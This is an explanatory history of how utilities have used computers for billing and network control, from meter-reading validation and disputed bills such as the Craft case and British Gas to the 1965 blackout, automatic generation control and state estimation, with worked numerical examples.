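# Computers in charge of utilities: a history of billing and control failures, and how people are kept accountable

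## How a utility bills its customers and runs its network

A utility is a company or public body that supplies electricity, gas or water through a fixed network of wires or pipes. It measures what each customer uses, collects payment, and keeps the network's voltage, pressure and flow within safe limits. Utilities began using computers for billing in the 1950s and for network control in the 1960s. They are now adding machine learning (programs that learn patterns from data) and AI agents (software that uses an AI model to plan steps and carries them out through other programs).

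Both jobs run as a chain of steps, and a mistake at one step passes to the next unless somebody or something catches it.

### From the meter to the bill

Billing starts with a meter that keeps a running total. A meter reader records the number on the dial, or the meter transmits it. The utility's customer information system, the software that holds accounts, tariffs, readings, bills and debts, then subtracts the previous number from the new one. This subtraction can go wrong because a dial that runs out of digits starts again at zero. In its *Standards for Validating, Editing, and Estimating Monthly and Interval Data*, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's utilities, gives the example of a dial that moves from 99968 to 00294. The customer has used 326 units, but a program that ignored the rollover would calculate minus 99,674.

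The program then validates the figure by checking whether it is plausible enough to bill. Under the California rules, it compares the customer's average daily use with their average for the same period a year earlier, or for the previous billing period if there is no year-old figure. Anything from 40% to 200% of the old average passes, so a household that averaged 10 kilowatt-hours a day last June passes this June if it averages between 4 and 20. The program skips the test if the utility has less than 27 days of history for that customer at that address.

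The test is meant to catch misread dials, broken or inaccurate meters, theft and wrong multipliers (the factors that convert some meters' readings into actual use), but it can miss some of these. If a meter suddenly starts to miss half of what flows through it, its reading will be 50% of last year's figure, which still passes. A multiplier that has been wrong since installation will probably never be flagged, because last year's figure contains the same mistake.

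The CPUC also allows a tighter check based on how use has changed among similar customers in the area. In its sample calculation, a customer who used 400 kilowatt-hours the month before passes if the new figure is between 354 and 446. Applied to the same 400, the 40%-to-200% test would accept anything from 160 to 800. A narrower band catches more errors but also rejects more correct readings, and someone has to deal with each rejection. The rules allow the width to be adjusted to control the error rate, so management partly decides how many doubtful accounts a person sees.

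An *exception* is a reading or account that the billing program rejects and passes to a person. Current software also generates exceptions. *Understanding VEE Rules*, a manual for Oracle's utility software, describes validation rules that generate an exception when a reading fails their conditions, and utilities can add their own rules.

In California, when a reading is rejected, the meter reader may immediately read the dial again. If the number is the same, it counts as verified even though it failed the test. This confirms what the dial shows, but not that the meter works. If the number differs, the program treats the first reading as a misread and runs the check again. Staff may also investigate a rejected reading and accept it if they find a reason for it. If nobody verifies the reading, the rules require an estimate. Because investigation is optional but estimation is compulsory, a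 short-staffed utility can end up estimating large numbers of readings without breaking these rules.

An *estimated bill* is a bill that the utility calculates from past use because it has no valid meter reading. For meters that record use in short intervals, the California method fills a gap of two hours or less with a straight line between the readings on either side, and a longer gap with the average of selected reference days. If estimates run low for months, the next real reading produces a *catch-up bill*, which charges for all the unbilled or underestimated use at once.

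Once the program has a figure for use, it applies the tariff, the utility's schedule of prices. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour plus a fixed charge of $10 a month, a customer who uses 300 kilowatt-hours in a month owes $70. Real tariffs also include price bands, time-of-day rates, discounts and taxes, and staff have to enter each change. An error in a price table affects every customer on that tariff, and the validation step won't catch it because it checks only the amount used.

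After a bill goes out, the system matches payments to accounts. If no payment arrives, the utility sends reminders, then a final notice, and then disconnects the customer. The United States had no full national count of disconnections until April 2026, when the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics office, published its first survey of them. According to The Texas Tribune, the agency found 13.4 million disconnections of residential electricity service in 2024. Energy Central's *The results are in for the first state-by-state report* puts the number of final notices sent to electricity customers that year at around 95 million, or about seven for every disconnection. EIA's *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report* (2026) explains that the survey collected notices, disconnections and reconnections that followed non-payment. These totals don't show how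 many of the unpaid bills were wrong.

Different companies may handle metering, billing and disconnection. In much of Texas, a retailer bills the customer and submits the customer's details for disconnection to a separate network company, which the customer did not choose. The Energy and Policy Institute's *New nationwide data reveals utility specific disconnection information* notes that the federal figures do not identify the retailers with the most disconnections. In Australia, *Metering procedures, guidelines and processes*, from the energy market operator AEMO, sets one list of duties for firms that provide meters and another for reading them and processing and delivering the data. A customer disputing a wrong bill may therefore be dealing with a company that did not read the meter and does not control the disconnection switch.

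### From the sensor to the valve

*Operational technology* means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office systems. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in a 2023 guide to securing such systems. A sensor measures something physical, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) carries it out. The loop repeats every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others.

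One control loop can run a tank and its pump, but a network spread over a whole region also needs a place from which people can see all of it. A *supervisory control and data acquisition* (SCADA) system provides this by collecting measurements from remote equipment and sending it commands. At each substation or pumping station, a small computer reads the local sensors and runs the local equipment. It sends the readings to a server in the control room by telephone line, cable, fibre, radio or satellite, a process called telemetry. The server polls each site at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples), and urgent alarms can interrupt the cycle. An operator looks at the display, decides what to do and sends a command back the same way.

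With 60-second polling, a value on the operator's display may be a minute old. The display also covers only the points that have sensors. Large electricity control rooms also use an *energy management system*, software that turns the measurements into alarms, forecasts and an estimate of the whole grid's condition.

The operator's role ranges from controlling everything by hand to watching a controller that measures the result of its last action and corrects itself. Some systems between these extremes keep a *human in the loop*, meaning the machine cannot act until a person approves. The simplest case is a plain monitoring system, in which the sensor is not connected to any actuator and nothing happens until a person reads the value and responds.

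*Protection* operates separately from this chain. A protective relay measures the current or voltage at one piece of equipment and disconnects it automatically when the measurement crosses a limit. NIST notes that such devices usually carry local programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. An engineer chooses the limit months or years beforehand, and nobody approves each disconnection.

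Some industrial plants have a related arrangement, the safety instrumented system, which uses sensors, logic and actuators to bring a process to a safe state once it crosses a preset threshold. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls to avoid a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup. Some modern designs let the two communicate, which gives operators more information but makes the two systems less separate.

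### How much time an operator has

Wires store practically no electricity, so generators have to produce what customers are drawing at that moment, plus what the network loses on the way. Batteries and pumped-water plants can help only by supplying power as a generator does or drawing it as a customer does. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes at first from the rotation of the heavy generators. They slow down, and the frequency of the whole grid falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second. Automatic governors respond within seconds by opening the steam or water valves wider. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest supplied. Protective equipment has to disconnect a short circuit even faster, in a fraction of a second. These first automatic responses are over before an operator has read the alarm.

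Operators of water and gas networks often have more time to think, telephone a colleague or send someone to look. A town's reservoirs and towers can fill overnight and drain by gravity through the day, so a pump may stop for hours before taps run dry. Gas pipes hold a reserve because the gas is under pressure, and when supply falls short, the pressure drops over minutes or hours. But this storage helps mainly with shortages. When pressure rises too far, because a valve slams shut on moving liquid or a regulator feeds high-pressure gas into low-pressure pipes, operators may have only minutes or seconds to respond.

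Utility networks also depend on one another. NIST describes a hypothetical chain of failures in ordinary equipment, starting with a fault in the microwave links of an electricity company's SCADA system. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a wide blackout. The blackout then affects water treatment, gas production and pipelines, which all need electricity.

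### What a utility delegates

The labels "automated" and "manual" are too coarse to describe a utility. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that machines can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each class has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so a single system can be highly automated in one class and mostly manual in another. The scheme fits both billing and network control.

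| Stage | A billing task | A control task |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collecting the meter reading | Polling a substation for its voltages |
| Analysing it | Comparing the reading with last year's use | Comparing the flow on a line with its limit and raising an alarm |
| Choosing an action | Selecting which unpaid accounts to disconnect | Deciding which generator should produce more |
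| Carrying it out | Sending the command that cuts off the supply | Opening a breaker or closing a valve |

When a utility automates the first two rows, its staff get better information. When it also automates the third, staff review the machine's choices, and after the fourth they may learn of an action only from its effects. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation replaces some of people's work but also changes what they do, and can require operators to do new coordination work. They wanted designers to judge each step first by how it affects human performance, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

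Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with a fellow researcher that models like this scheme may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions fit poorly with observations of real workplaces. That is a good reason not to rely on the scheme to predict what an operator will do, but it is still useful for stating exactly which task a utility handed over.

### Why utilities automate

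The most obvious reason to have a program check meter readings is cost. If a utility had a million readings a month and a clerk needed five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take some 83,000 hours a month, the work of about 520 people. If a program approved 99% of the readings and clerks checked the rest, about five people could do it.

Speed matters more in the control room than in billing, and no operator can react as fast as a relay. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet some timing requirements reliably and consistently, and that automatic controllers may then be necessary. In the same guide, NIST calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations and makes people responsible for judging, in complex systems, whether each control action serves the larger objective. Consistency is useful in billing too, but a program applies the same rule to every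 account even when the rule is wrong.

Evidence for the newest gains, from AI, is thinner. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. It lists efficiency, better decisions and lower costs among the potential benefits of AI for infrastructure operators, but gives no measured results for them. The 25% cut in downtime and 15% cut in maintenance costs it mentions are targets in a fictional planning exercise.

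### Three questions for every failure

The cases in this history range from wrong water bills to regional blackouts. They can be compared by asking who could notice the error, who had both the authority and the time to stop it, and who was held accountable for it afterwards.

The person who notices a failure is often not the person who can stop it. A customer whose bill is ten times the usual amount notices immediately but can only complain. The call-centre worker who takes the complaint may also see that the figure is absurd but not have permission to withdraw it. A grid operator may have full authority to cut off a city district but only seconds to use it. When a relay trips wrongly, the last person who could have prevented it was whoever chose or approved the setting.

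Answering for an error can mean explaining it, paying for it, or losing a job or licence over it. On the control of physical equipment, CISA and its partner agencies write that "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," though that sentence doesn't specify which humans. The agencies advise operators to define the roles of data owners, model developers and users clearly, to prevent confusion over who is responsible if an incident occurs, but the advice is voluntary.

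## Computers take over the bill, 1950s to 1990s

Before computers, clerks did a utility's billing by hand in ledgers. A clerk copied each meter reading onto the customer's page, subtracted the previous one, looked up the price and wrote out the bill. Earlier months were on the same page, so an attentive clerk had a fair chance of noticing a figure that made no sense. Later, operators punched each reading into a card, and machines sorted the cards, did the arithmetic and printed the bills. In the 1950s large companies began moving the whole job to computers that kept customer records on magnetic tape.

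Commonwealth Edison in Chicago is a well-documented early case. *IBM 705 III* (1961), an entry in a survey of computers by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL), describes the company's daily work. The company had about two million customers and billed most of them every two months. Each day its computer posted 50,000 meter readings, printed 50,000 bills and recorded payments on about 50,000 accounts. It also updated some 300,000 accounts a day, so each account was updated about once a week. Staff who dealt with the public worked from printed listings, which might have been days old when a customer rang to say she had paid.

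The machines were expensive, and switching to them was slow. Commonwealth Edison's earlier computer cost $34,190 a month to rent for the main shift alone, according to BRL's *IBM 702*. At one light and power company, the changeover took five years and affected more than 1,600 employees in two divisions, according to the case study *Observations on the Dynamics of a Change to Electronic Data-Processing Equipment* (*Administrative Science Quarterly*, 1960).

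### A billing run in the 1960s

These computers worked in batches. Staff collected a day's readings and payments, and the machine processed them together in account order. Honeywell's *Public Utility Customer Accounting*, a sales brochure for a 1960s computer, describes the steps for a utility with about 150,000 customers. That computer's memory held 24,000 characters, roughly ten pages of text.

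Four days before a scheduled reading, the computer printed a sheet with the highest and lowest readings expected for each meter. The sheet had separate spaces for readings above or below that range, so the first check took place at the meter, where the reader could look at the dial again.

Operators at the computer centre then punched the readings into cards. The program sorted them by route and estimated any missed or rejected reading "whenever possible". It then posted the day's payments and changes to the master file and calculated the bills. At this stage it ran what Honeywell called a hi-lo check, which compared use with the expected range, and printed investigation orders for accounts that needed a person's attention. The other accounts went on to pricing and printing.

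When the program updated the master file each day, it also produced reminders, notices for the collector and shut-off notices for overdue accounts. It treated the balance on the tape as correct, so a payment posted to the wrong account could lead to a threat of disconnection without anyone having looked at either account.

Niagara Mohawk, an electricity and gas company in New York State, computerised its billing in 1960. *Data Collection and Customer Billing* (Business Press International, 1969) describes how, by the end of the decade, its meter readers marked figures on paper forms, which an optical scanner read at 750 a minute. The scanner rejected about 1% of the forms as unreadable, and staff punched those by hand, but it accepted wrong figures if they were clearly marked. The billing run later wrote a separate tape of "billing exceptions" for the district offices to investigate, so judging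 doubtful accounts, which had been part of writing the bill, became a separate job.

### How wide a range to accept

The length of that list depended on the range of use the program accepted. Suppose a household that normally uses 300 units between readings had a last reading of 4,210. A program that accepts use within 50% of normal will take anything from 150 to 450 units, or a new reading between 4,360 and 4,660. The dial now shows 4,520. If the meter reader swaps two digits and writes 4,250, the use comes out at 40 units and the program rejects it. If the reader writes 4,620, the use comes out at 410 units instead of 310, and the program bills it. A 25% range would have caught that mistake, because its upper limit is 4,585.

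Real usage also varies, because people go on holiday, have babies and buy heaters. The table below illustrates the trade-off for a million readings a month, of which 1% are wrong. Its percentages are invented, and it assumes that staff correct every wrong reading they are sent.

| Accepted use, compared with normal | Correct readings rejected | Wrong readings caught | Exceptions for staff | Wrong bills sent |
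|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 125% | 10% (99,000) | 90% (9,000) | 108,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% to 150% | 3% (29,700) | 70% (7,000) | 36,700 | 3,000 |
| 40% to 200% | 1% (9,900) | 50% (5,000) | 14,900 | 5,000 |

If each exception takes five minutes to check, the narrowest range needs about 56 clerks and the widest about eight. A manager who switches from the narrowest range to the widest saves 48 salaries but sends out 4,000 more wrong bills a month, which customers then have to find themselves. But with the narrowest range, eleven of every twelve exceptions are correct readings, and a clerk who has just cleared eleven good accounts may well approve the twelfth without checking it properly.

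### How low estimates build a catch-up bill

Suppose a household used 350 units of electricity a month, then bought an electric heater and now uses 500. For five months the meter reader finds nobody at home, and the program bills for 350 units each time, leaving every bill 150 units short. In the sixth month the reader gets in, and the next bill covers that month's 500 units plus the missing 750. At 20 cents a unit, the household receives a bill for $250 after five bills of $70. The total is right, since the customer did use the electricity, but a family that had budgeted for $70 may still struggle to pay it.

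A use of 1,250 units is more than three and a half times the 350 that the program treats as normal, so it falls outside all three ranges in the table. The program would reject a correct reading because it worked out "normal" from its own estimates. If nobody investigates and the program replaces the reading with another estimate, the customer gets a sixth bill for 350 units and the hidden debt grows from 750 units to 900.

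### What people meant by "computer error"

In 1979 Theodor Sterling published a survey of computer errors affecting the public, *Consumer difficulties with computerized transactions*, in *Communications of the ACM*. He had co-founded the Vancouver Computer Ombudsman in 1973, according to the author's note in his *Computer ombudsman* (1980). The survey found that about 40% of individuals or households with an average number of accounts encountered at least one error a year, and that 80% of the errors concerned billing. Getting errors corrected was often difficult, and attempts sometimes failed.

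Sterling's figures cover many types of account, so they do not give an error rate for utilities. The companies also need not have been especially careless to produce such figures. Even if only one bill in a hundred is wrong, a household that receives 60 bills a year from all its suppliers has about a 45% chance of getting at least one wrong bill.

Billing mistakes took a long time to fix, partly because the program kept acting on them while the customer wrote letters. Creative Computing (1976), a hobbyist magazine, described the familiar case of a shopper who returned a purchase and was charged interest on it for about six months, until a person read one of the shopper's letters.

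Companies tended to call all of this "computer error". Consumer Watchdog's *Protecting Against Billing Abuse* points out that the phrase made it sound as if the company wasn't responsible, although such errors trace back to programmers, engineers or the people entering data. The phrase also lumped together faults that need different repairs: mistakes in the program, wrong figures given to a sound program, and company rules or staff that treated customers badly even when the figures were right.

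Harvey Sande's dispute with the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was at least partly about a wrong figure. His meter showed 389 therms of gas for the month to mid-February 1975, when his previous high was 292. The billing program had subtracted correctly in both January and February, but PG&E explained that a meter reader had read the dial 100 therms too low in January, so the February bill included the difference. Without those 100 therms, February comes to 289, an ordinary winter month for that house.

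The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 85661*, issued in April 1976, also shows why nobody had noticed. PG&E's readers covered about 700 meters each working day, or one every 41 seconds over eight hours, including walking. The company rotated their routes so that nobody read the same meter two months running, and none of the three readers who testified could remember this one. Sande's electricity use had also jumped, to 1,538 kilowatt-hours from a previous high of 1,100. PG&E could offer only possible causes for that increase, such as another misreading, or the tenants' electric heater and heated waterbed. The commission denied the complaint because the evidence did not demonstrate an error in metering or billing. In practice, a customer had to prove a fault in a process that only the company could see. English courts later created a similar burden by presuming that computers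 work properly.

Meters could also be wrong. In *Utilities' Metering and Billing Errors Abuse Consumers*, the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote that a large share of gas meters ran fast after eight or nine years, and that companies had left some untested for more than 30 years. He described a Washington lawyer whose water bill was usually $50 or $60. After a long absence, the lawyer received a bill for $337, and the water department told him that the bill matched the meter reading.

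### The right to dispute a bill before disconnection

The most important American ruling on these disputes grew out of double billing at a house in Memphis. Willie and Mary Craft moved into the house, a former duplex, in October 1972. It still had two sets of gas and electric meters, but they understood from the seller that the second set was no longer in use. In 1973 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division (MLG&W), began sending them two bills a month, one of them addressed to "Willie C. Craft" instead of Willie S. That October a meter reader told them that both sets were running. They paid a contractor to combine the meters, but he did the job badly, and the two bills kept coming until January 1974. By then MLG&W had cut off their service five times.

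Mary Craft missed work several times to go to the utility's office, but nobody there gave her a satisfactory explanation or told her where to take the matter next. MLG&W had credit counsellors and supervisors who could look into disputed bills, and it processed 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973. But its secretary-treasurer admitted at trial that it had never sent customers a description of the procedure, so they heard about it by word of mouth, if at all.

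The Crafts sued, and in *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division et al. v. Craft et al* (1978) six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with them. Tennessee law let a utility disconnect a customer for not paying a just bill, but not "at will". Justice Powell reasoned that this gave the customer a kind of property in continued service. The Fourteenth Amendment bars a state from taking property without due process, and it applied to MLG&W because the utility was a division of the city.

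The majority decided how much process was due by weighing what the customer stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden of preventing one. Losing heat or water even briefly could threaten health. Powell wrote that the risk of wrongful disconnection, "given the necessary reliance on computers, is not insubstantial". He cited an earlier case, in which 16% of the complaints investigated by New York's utility commission had ended in an adjustment for the customer. That is a share of complaints, so it is a poor guide to how many bills were wrong. The burden looked small because MLG&W already let at least 30 days pass between posting a bill and cutting off supply, which left time for a meeting.

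The Court held that a disconnection notice must tell customers that they can dispute the bill and how to do it. Before the cut-off, customers must also be able to take their complaint to a designated employee with the power to correct the bill, though an informal conversation is enough. The justices did not decide whether customers were entitled to an impartial decision-maker or a written answer. A utility that still thought the bill was right after the meeting could disconnect. Because the ruling rested on limits to government power, it did not by itself bind privately owned companies.

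Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, thought this trivialised the Constitution. MLG&W's notices carried a telephone number, and the 30 or 40 employees who answered it could each delay a cut-off for three days. A homeowner, he wrote, "surely need not be told how to complain" about a utility bill. He argued that customers could also pay, avoid disconnection and claim a refund, and that the threat of damages would keep the utility careful. The majority replied that many people could not afford to pay first. Even MLG&W's instalment plan required half of the overdue bill at once, and the sums were usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

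Stevens had a good point about the facts. The two accounts were for two sets of meters that were both running, so most of the apparent double billing was one household's use split across two bills. The trial judge had suggested a credit of only $35, for duplicate charges and the expense of the disconnections. The employee who told Mary Craft that she had to pay the other bill as well was largely right. But Craft needed somebody to explain why, and according to one of Stevens's own footnotes, the trial judge apparently believed that more help early on would have avoided the cost. The computer had billed the accounts in its records, and the contractor's bad work and a poor complaints procedure had more to do with the five disconnections than any program did.

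Ten years later an inquiry in Canada, where *Craft* did not apply, found bad procedures in which computers played little part. Complaints to the provincial ombudsman about B.C. Hydro, British Columbia's publicly owned electricity and gas company, had risen from 49 in 1981 to 365 in 1985, and most concerned debt collection. The British Columbia Ombudsman's *B.C. Hydro's Collection of Residential Accounts* (1988) drew on questionnaires from 273 collection staff. Some of them used legally unsound "rules of thumb" to decide who owed an unpaid bill, and threatened disconnection where the company's tariff did not allow it. The ombudsman's office had usually resolved individual complaints, but the same kinds kept recurring. B.C. Hydro agreed to stop the unauthorised threats, to separate deciding who owed money from collecting it, and to set up a formal process for disputes.

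### British Gas, 1994 and 1996

In January 1994, a faulty program at British Gas, which then supplied gas to homes throughout Great Britain, wrongly marked 15,000 customers as having missed a payment. *Computer upsets 15,000 gas customers* (Schoon, 1994) reports that the company's south-eastern computer made the errors over three days while scanning the accounts of people who paid by direct debit, which lets a company collect money from a customer's bank account. Each customer received a letter in the accounts manager's name asking for payment within 14 days. Nobody at British Gas checked such letters before they went out. The company learned of the mistake when hundreds of customers telephoned. It then stopped the letters, apologised and blamed the programming.

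Sending demands without review was normal by then. EDP Analyzer (1977), an American newsletter on data processing, had reported that US federal agencies' computers triggered more than 1.7 billion payments, bills and other documents a year without anybody checking them. In the British Gas case, the lack of review did limited harm because a person could still intervene after the letter went out and before the customer was disconnected. Customers checked the demands themselves, and the company spent several thousand pounds on apologies.

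The trouble in 1996 was much larger. British Gas had moved its 19 million household customers to a new billing system in the same year that its servicing business changed computers. The new systems sent thousands of people, including 12,000 in eastern England, reminders that warned of disconnection before they had received a first bill. The company also took £3,796 from the bank account of a doctor in Middlesex after assuring him that he owed £39. With direct debit, the company could take money by mistake before the customer had a chance to dispute the bill.

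Streeter (1996), in *How British Gas became a 'national joke'*, found that customers could not get through to British Gas to complain about billing. The company had shed 25,000 staff in recent years, 3,000 of them in customer service and support. Callers turned instead to the Gas Consumers Council, the official watchdog. It received 100 calls an hour and had to close its London office every afternoon for a week to deal with the backlog. Some people rang the emergency line for gas leaks by mistake, and the pipeline business worried that this could delay its response to real leaks.

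British Gas said a computer virus was a possible cause. Ian Powe, the council's director, blamed the company for installing untried systems too quickly, with too few staff and at the wrong time of year. Both explanations could be true, but only Powe's accounts for the unanswered calls. Utilities that replaced their billing systems after 2005 faced the same choice between meeting a deadline and keeping enough experienced people to handle errors.

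It was harder to establish who was responsible. The company said it had been forced to install the system in 18 months because the gas market was opening to competition. The regulator, Ofgas, said it had only held British Gas to the government's timetable, and the Department of Trade and Industry said the company had agreed that it could cope. British Gas did announce £70 million of spending and 700 extra staff. By then, some customers could also respond by changing supplier, under a trial of the open market in south-west England. British Gas had lost 15% of its 500,000 customers there. Its complaints record can't explain all of those departures, but the rival companies had 15% of the business and only 4% of the complaints.

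## Computers enter the control room, 1965 to the 1980s

Utilities were still moving their billing to computers in 1965. On the evening of 9 November that year, one protection relay in Ontario started a blackout that affected about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, some of whom had no electricity for 13 hours.

### A relay setting the operators did not know

The relay was at Sir Adam Beck No. 2, a hydroelectric plant on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. Five lines carried power north from the plant towards Toronto. Each had a primary relay to detect short circuits and a backup relay in case the primary relay or a circuit breaker failed. According to the Federal Power Commission (1965), the US regulator that investigated the blackout, a breaker failed to open during a fault in 1956, and the plant lost all its generation. Its owner, Ontario Hydro, reviewed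 the protection and in January 1963 set the backup relays to trip at about 375 megawatts (MW). The lines could safely carry considerably more, but a backup relay also has to detect faults beyond the next switching station, which requires a lower setting.

In 1963 the lines carried far less than 375 MW. By late 1965 breakdowns at a new steam plant had forced Ontario to import more power from the United States, and demand was rising towards its winter peak. On 9 November the flow on one line averaged 356 MW, only 19 MW below the relay's setting, and flows always fluctuate a little. At 5:16:11 p.m. the flow reached the setting and the relay disconnected a healthy line. Its load shifted to the other four lines, which exceeded their own relay settings and tripped within about 2.5 seconds.

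Ontario Hydro told the Commission that the staff running its system did not know about the 375 MW setting. A technician had turned a control handle just beforehand, but Time magazine reported that the failure was "no fault of the technician". The setting made sense when engineers chose it, but apparently nobody compared it with the flows as they grew.

About 1,500 MW that had been serving the Toronto area surged south and east through New York State. Within four seconds, relays had split the region into separate pieces. No operator could have intervened in that time, but an automatic scheme helped at a plant on the St Lawrence River. The plant's designers had planned for the loss of its lines, so five of its 16 generators disconnected and the rest kept supplying nearby factories. Beck had no such scheme because nobody had expected all five of its lines to fail at once.

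New York City's lights stayed on for about 12 minutes. The system operator at Consolidated Edison, the city's utility, had full authority to cut off some districts or disconnect from neighbouring companies, and either step might have saved the rest of the city. But the general guidance was to stay connected and help the neighbours, and he had no instructions on how low the frequency could fall before he should stop. The Commission found that he made no immediate clear-cut decision and suggested that unclear instruments might have been one reason. The company relied on about 1,100 MW of spare capacity in its running steam plants, which could not raise their output fast enough. One generator accounted for about 350 MW of that reserve but delivered at most 110 MW.

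Experts did not find the cause until 15 November. No equipment had broken where the failure began, so they had to reconstruct the event from the companies' recording charts. Meanwhile, each utility had to restore service without knowing whether the fault lay in its own network.

### Councils and computers

The Commission thought better protection or better-informed operators could perhaps have confined the blackout to Ontario and upstate New York. It left the choice of "automation or informed judgment" to further study. In a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, President Johnson wanted utilities to make widespread failures "not only improbable but impossible". On 5 June 1967 another large failure hit the mid-Atlantic states, and the next day a U.S. Senate committee questioned the Commission's chairman about it.

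The Commission's final report came out that summer. Friedlander (1968), in *Prevention of power failures*, counted 34 recommendations in it, including coordinated planning and operation of the main networks. In a passage quoted in *Power System Control Centers* (Wu, Moslehi and Bose, 2005), the Commission urged utilities to give control centres digital computers for "rapid checks on stable and safe capacity limits". The blackout sped up a change that had already begun, since Consolidated Edison and the neighbouring Niagara Mohawk had planned new control-room computers before it happened.

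It was less clear who should enforce any of this. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave the Commission no specific power over reliability, and no single state could regulate a grid that crossed its borders. Utilities in the north-east instead formed their own regional coordinating council in 1966, and other regions followed. In 1968 the industry created a continental body, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), as a result of the 1965 blackout, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004). NERC's operating rules were voluntary for its first decades.

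### Automatic generation control

The first routine operating decision that utilities gave to a machine was how much each power station should generate. Wu and colleagues trace this to the 1950s, when analog computers compared generation with demand. Digital computers took over in the 1960s as part of the first SCADA systems, and the combined function became known as *automatic generation control* (AGC).

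North American utilities divided the grid into control areas. Each area had to generate enough for its own customers, plus or minus the power it had agreed to sell or buy over the tie lines, which connect it to its neighbours. The governors on the generators stopped a fall in frequency but did not restore the normal value, so AGC corrected what remained. It used a number called the *area control error* (ACE), which in its basic form is:

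ACE = (NIₐ − NIₛ) − 10B(Fₐ − Fₛ)

- NIₐ is the actual net interchange: the power flowing out over all the tie lines minus the power flowing in, in MW.
- NIₛ is the scheduled net interchange.
- Fₐ is the actual frequency and Fₛ the scheduled one, in cycles a second (hertz).
- B is the frequency bias, a negative number that states how many MW the area should contribute for each 0.1 hertz of deviation. The factor of 10 converts it to MW per hertz.

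Suppose an area has agreed to export 200 MW but exports only 150. Its bias is −60 MW per 0.1 hertz, and the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60. The interchange term is 150 − 200 = −50. The frequency term is 10 × (−60) × (−0.02) = 12, so the ACE is −50 − 12 = −62. The area is generating 62 MW too little, and AGC signals its power stations to raise output.

Now suppose the same low frequency results from a breakdown in another area. Our area's governors have responded, and it exports 212 MW. The interchange term is now +12, the frequency term is still 12, and the ACE is zero. The extra 12 MW is the help the area is supposed to give its neighbours, so AGC does not correct it. Without the frequency term, AGC would treat the extra export as an error and cut it while the grid still needed it.

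AGC also divided output among power stations by cost. If one more megawatt-hour costs $20 at one plant and $25 at another, total cost falls when the first produces more and the second less, until the two costs are equal or a plant reaches its limit. The computer repeated the calculation every few seconds. Staff entered the schedules and could suspend the program, but they did not approve each command.

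The ACE measures whether an area is in balance, but not the load on any particular line. Just before the 1965 blackout the frequency was 59.98 hertz, which the Federal Power Commission considered typical for the early evening, so even perfect generation control would not have revealed the relay problem at Beck. AGC also acts on whatever the meters report. If a tie-line meter shows 150 MW when the area is exporting its scheduled 200 MW, AGC wrongly raises generation by 50 MW. Safe operation therefore required checking the meters and monitoring every important line.

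### Estimating the condition of the grid

Fred Schweppe, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a method for both. *Power System Static-State Estimation, Part I* (Schweppe and Wildes, 1970) defined the state of a grid as the size and angle of the voltage at every bus, the junction where lines, generators and customers connect. The angle describes when the alternating voltage peaks. It peaks slightly earlier at some buses than at others, and power flows from the earlier to the later. Once engineers know all the voltages and angles, they can calculate the flow on every line.

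In 1970 no meter measured those angles directly, and the available readings were incomplete. Schweppe and Wildes assumed live measurements on generators, all tie lines and only some of the high-voltage lines. They also expected small random errors in every reading. A *state estimator* deals with this by using more readings than it strictly needs and finding the state that fits them best. The relationship for each reading is:

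zᵢ = hᵢ(x) + eᵢ

Here zᵢ is reading number i, x is the unknown state, and eᵢ is the meter's error. The function hᵢ is the network model, which gives the reading a perfect meter would show if the state were x. The program builds it from the electrical characteristics of each line and a record of which lines are in service.

The estimator then chooses the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

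J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

This is the *weighted least squares* method, which Kekatos, in his lecture notes, credits to Schweppe. The symbol σᵢ is the typical error of meter i. A meter whose typical error is twice as large as another's counts for a quarter as much, so accurate meters have more influence on the result. The difference between a reading and its estimate, zᵢ − hᵢ(x), is the *residual*. A large residual is a sign that something is wrong.

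### Catching one wrong meter

In a simple example, three substations, A, B and C, are joined in a triangle by three identical lines. A generator at A produces 250 MW. Customers use 50 MW at B and 200 MW at C. If we ignore losses, the flow on each line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends, so the flow from A to C must equal the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. The only flows that satisfy this are 100 MW from A to B, 50 MW from B to C and 150 MW from A to C.

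Five meters measure the three flows, the generation at A and the demand at C. All have a typical error of 5 MW. Four are exactly right, but the meter on line A–C is faulty and shows 90 MW instead of 150. Weighted least squares gives this result:

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, A to B | 100 | 95 | +5 |
| Flow, B to C | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| Flow, A to C | 90 | 140 | −50 |
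| Generation at A | 250 | 235 | +15 |
| Demand at C | 200 | 185 | +15 |

The first test checks whether the readings as a whole fit the model. The squared residuals add up to 3,000, and dividing by 5² gives 120. With five readings and two independent unknowns, ordinary meter errors would produce a figure of about 3 on average, and more than 7.8 only one time in 20. So 120 almost certainly means a bad reading or a mistake in the model.

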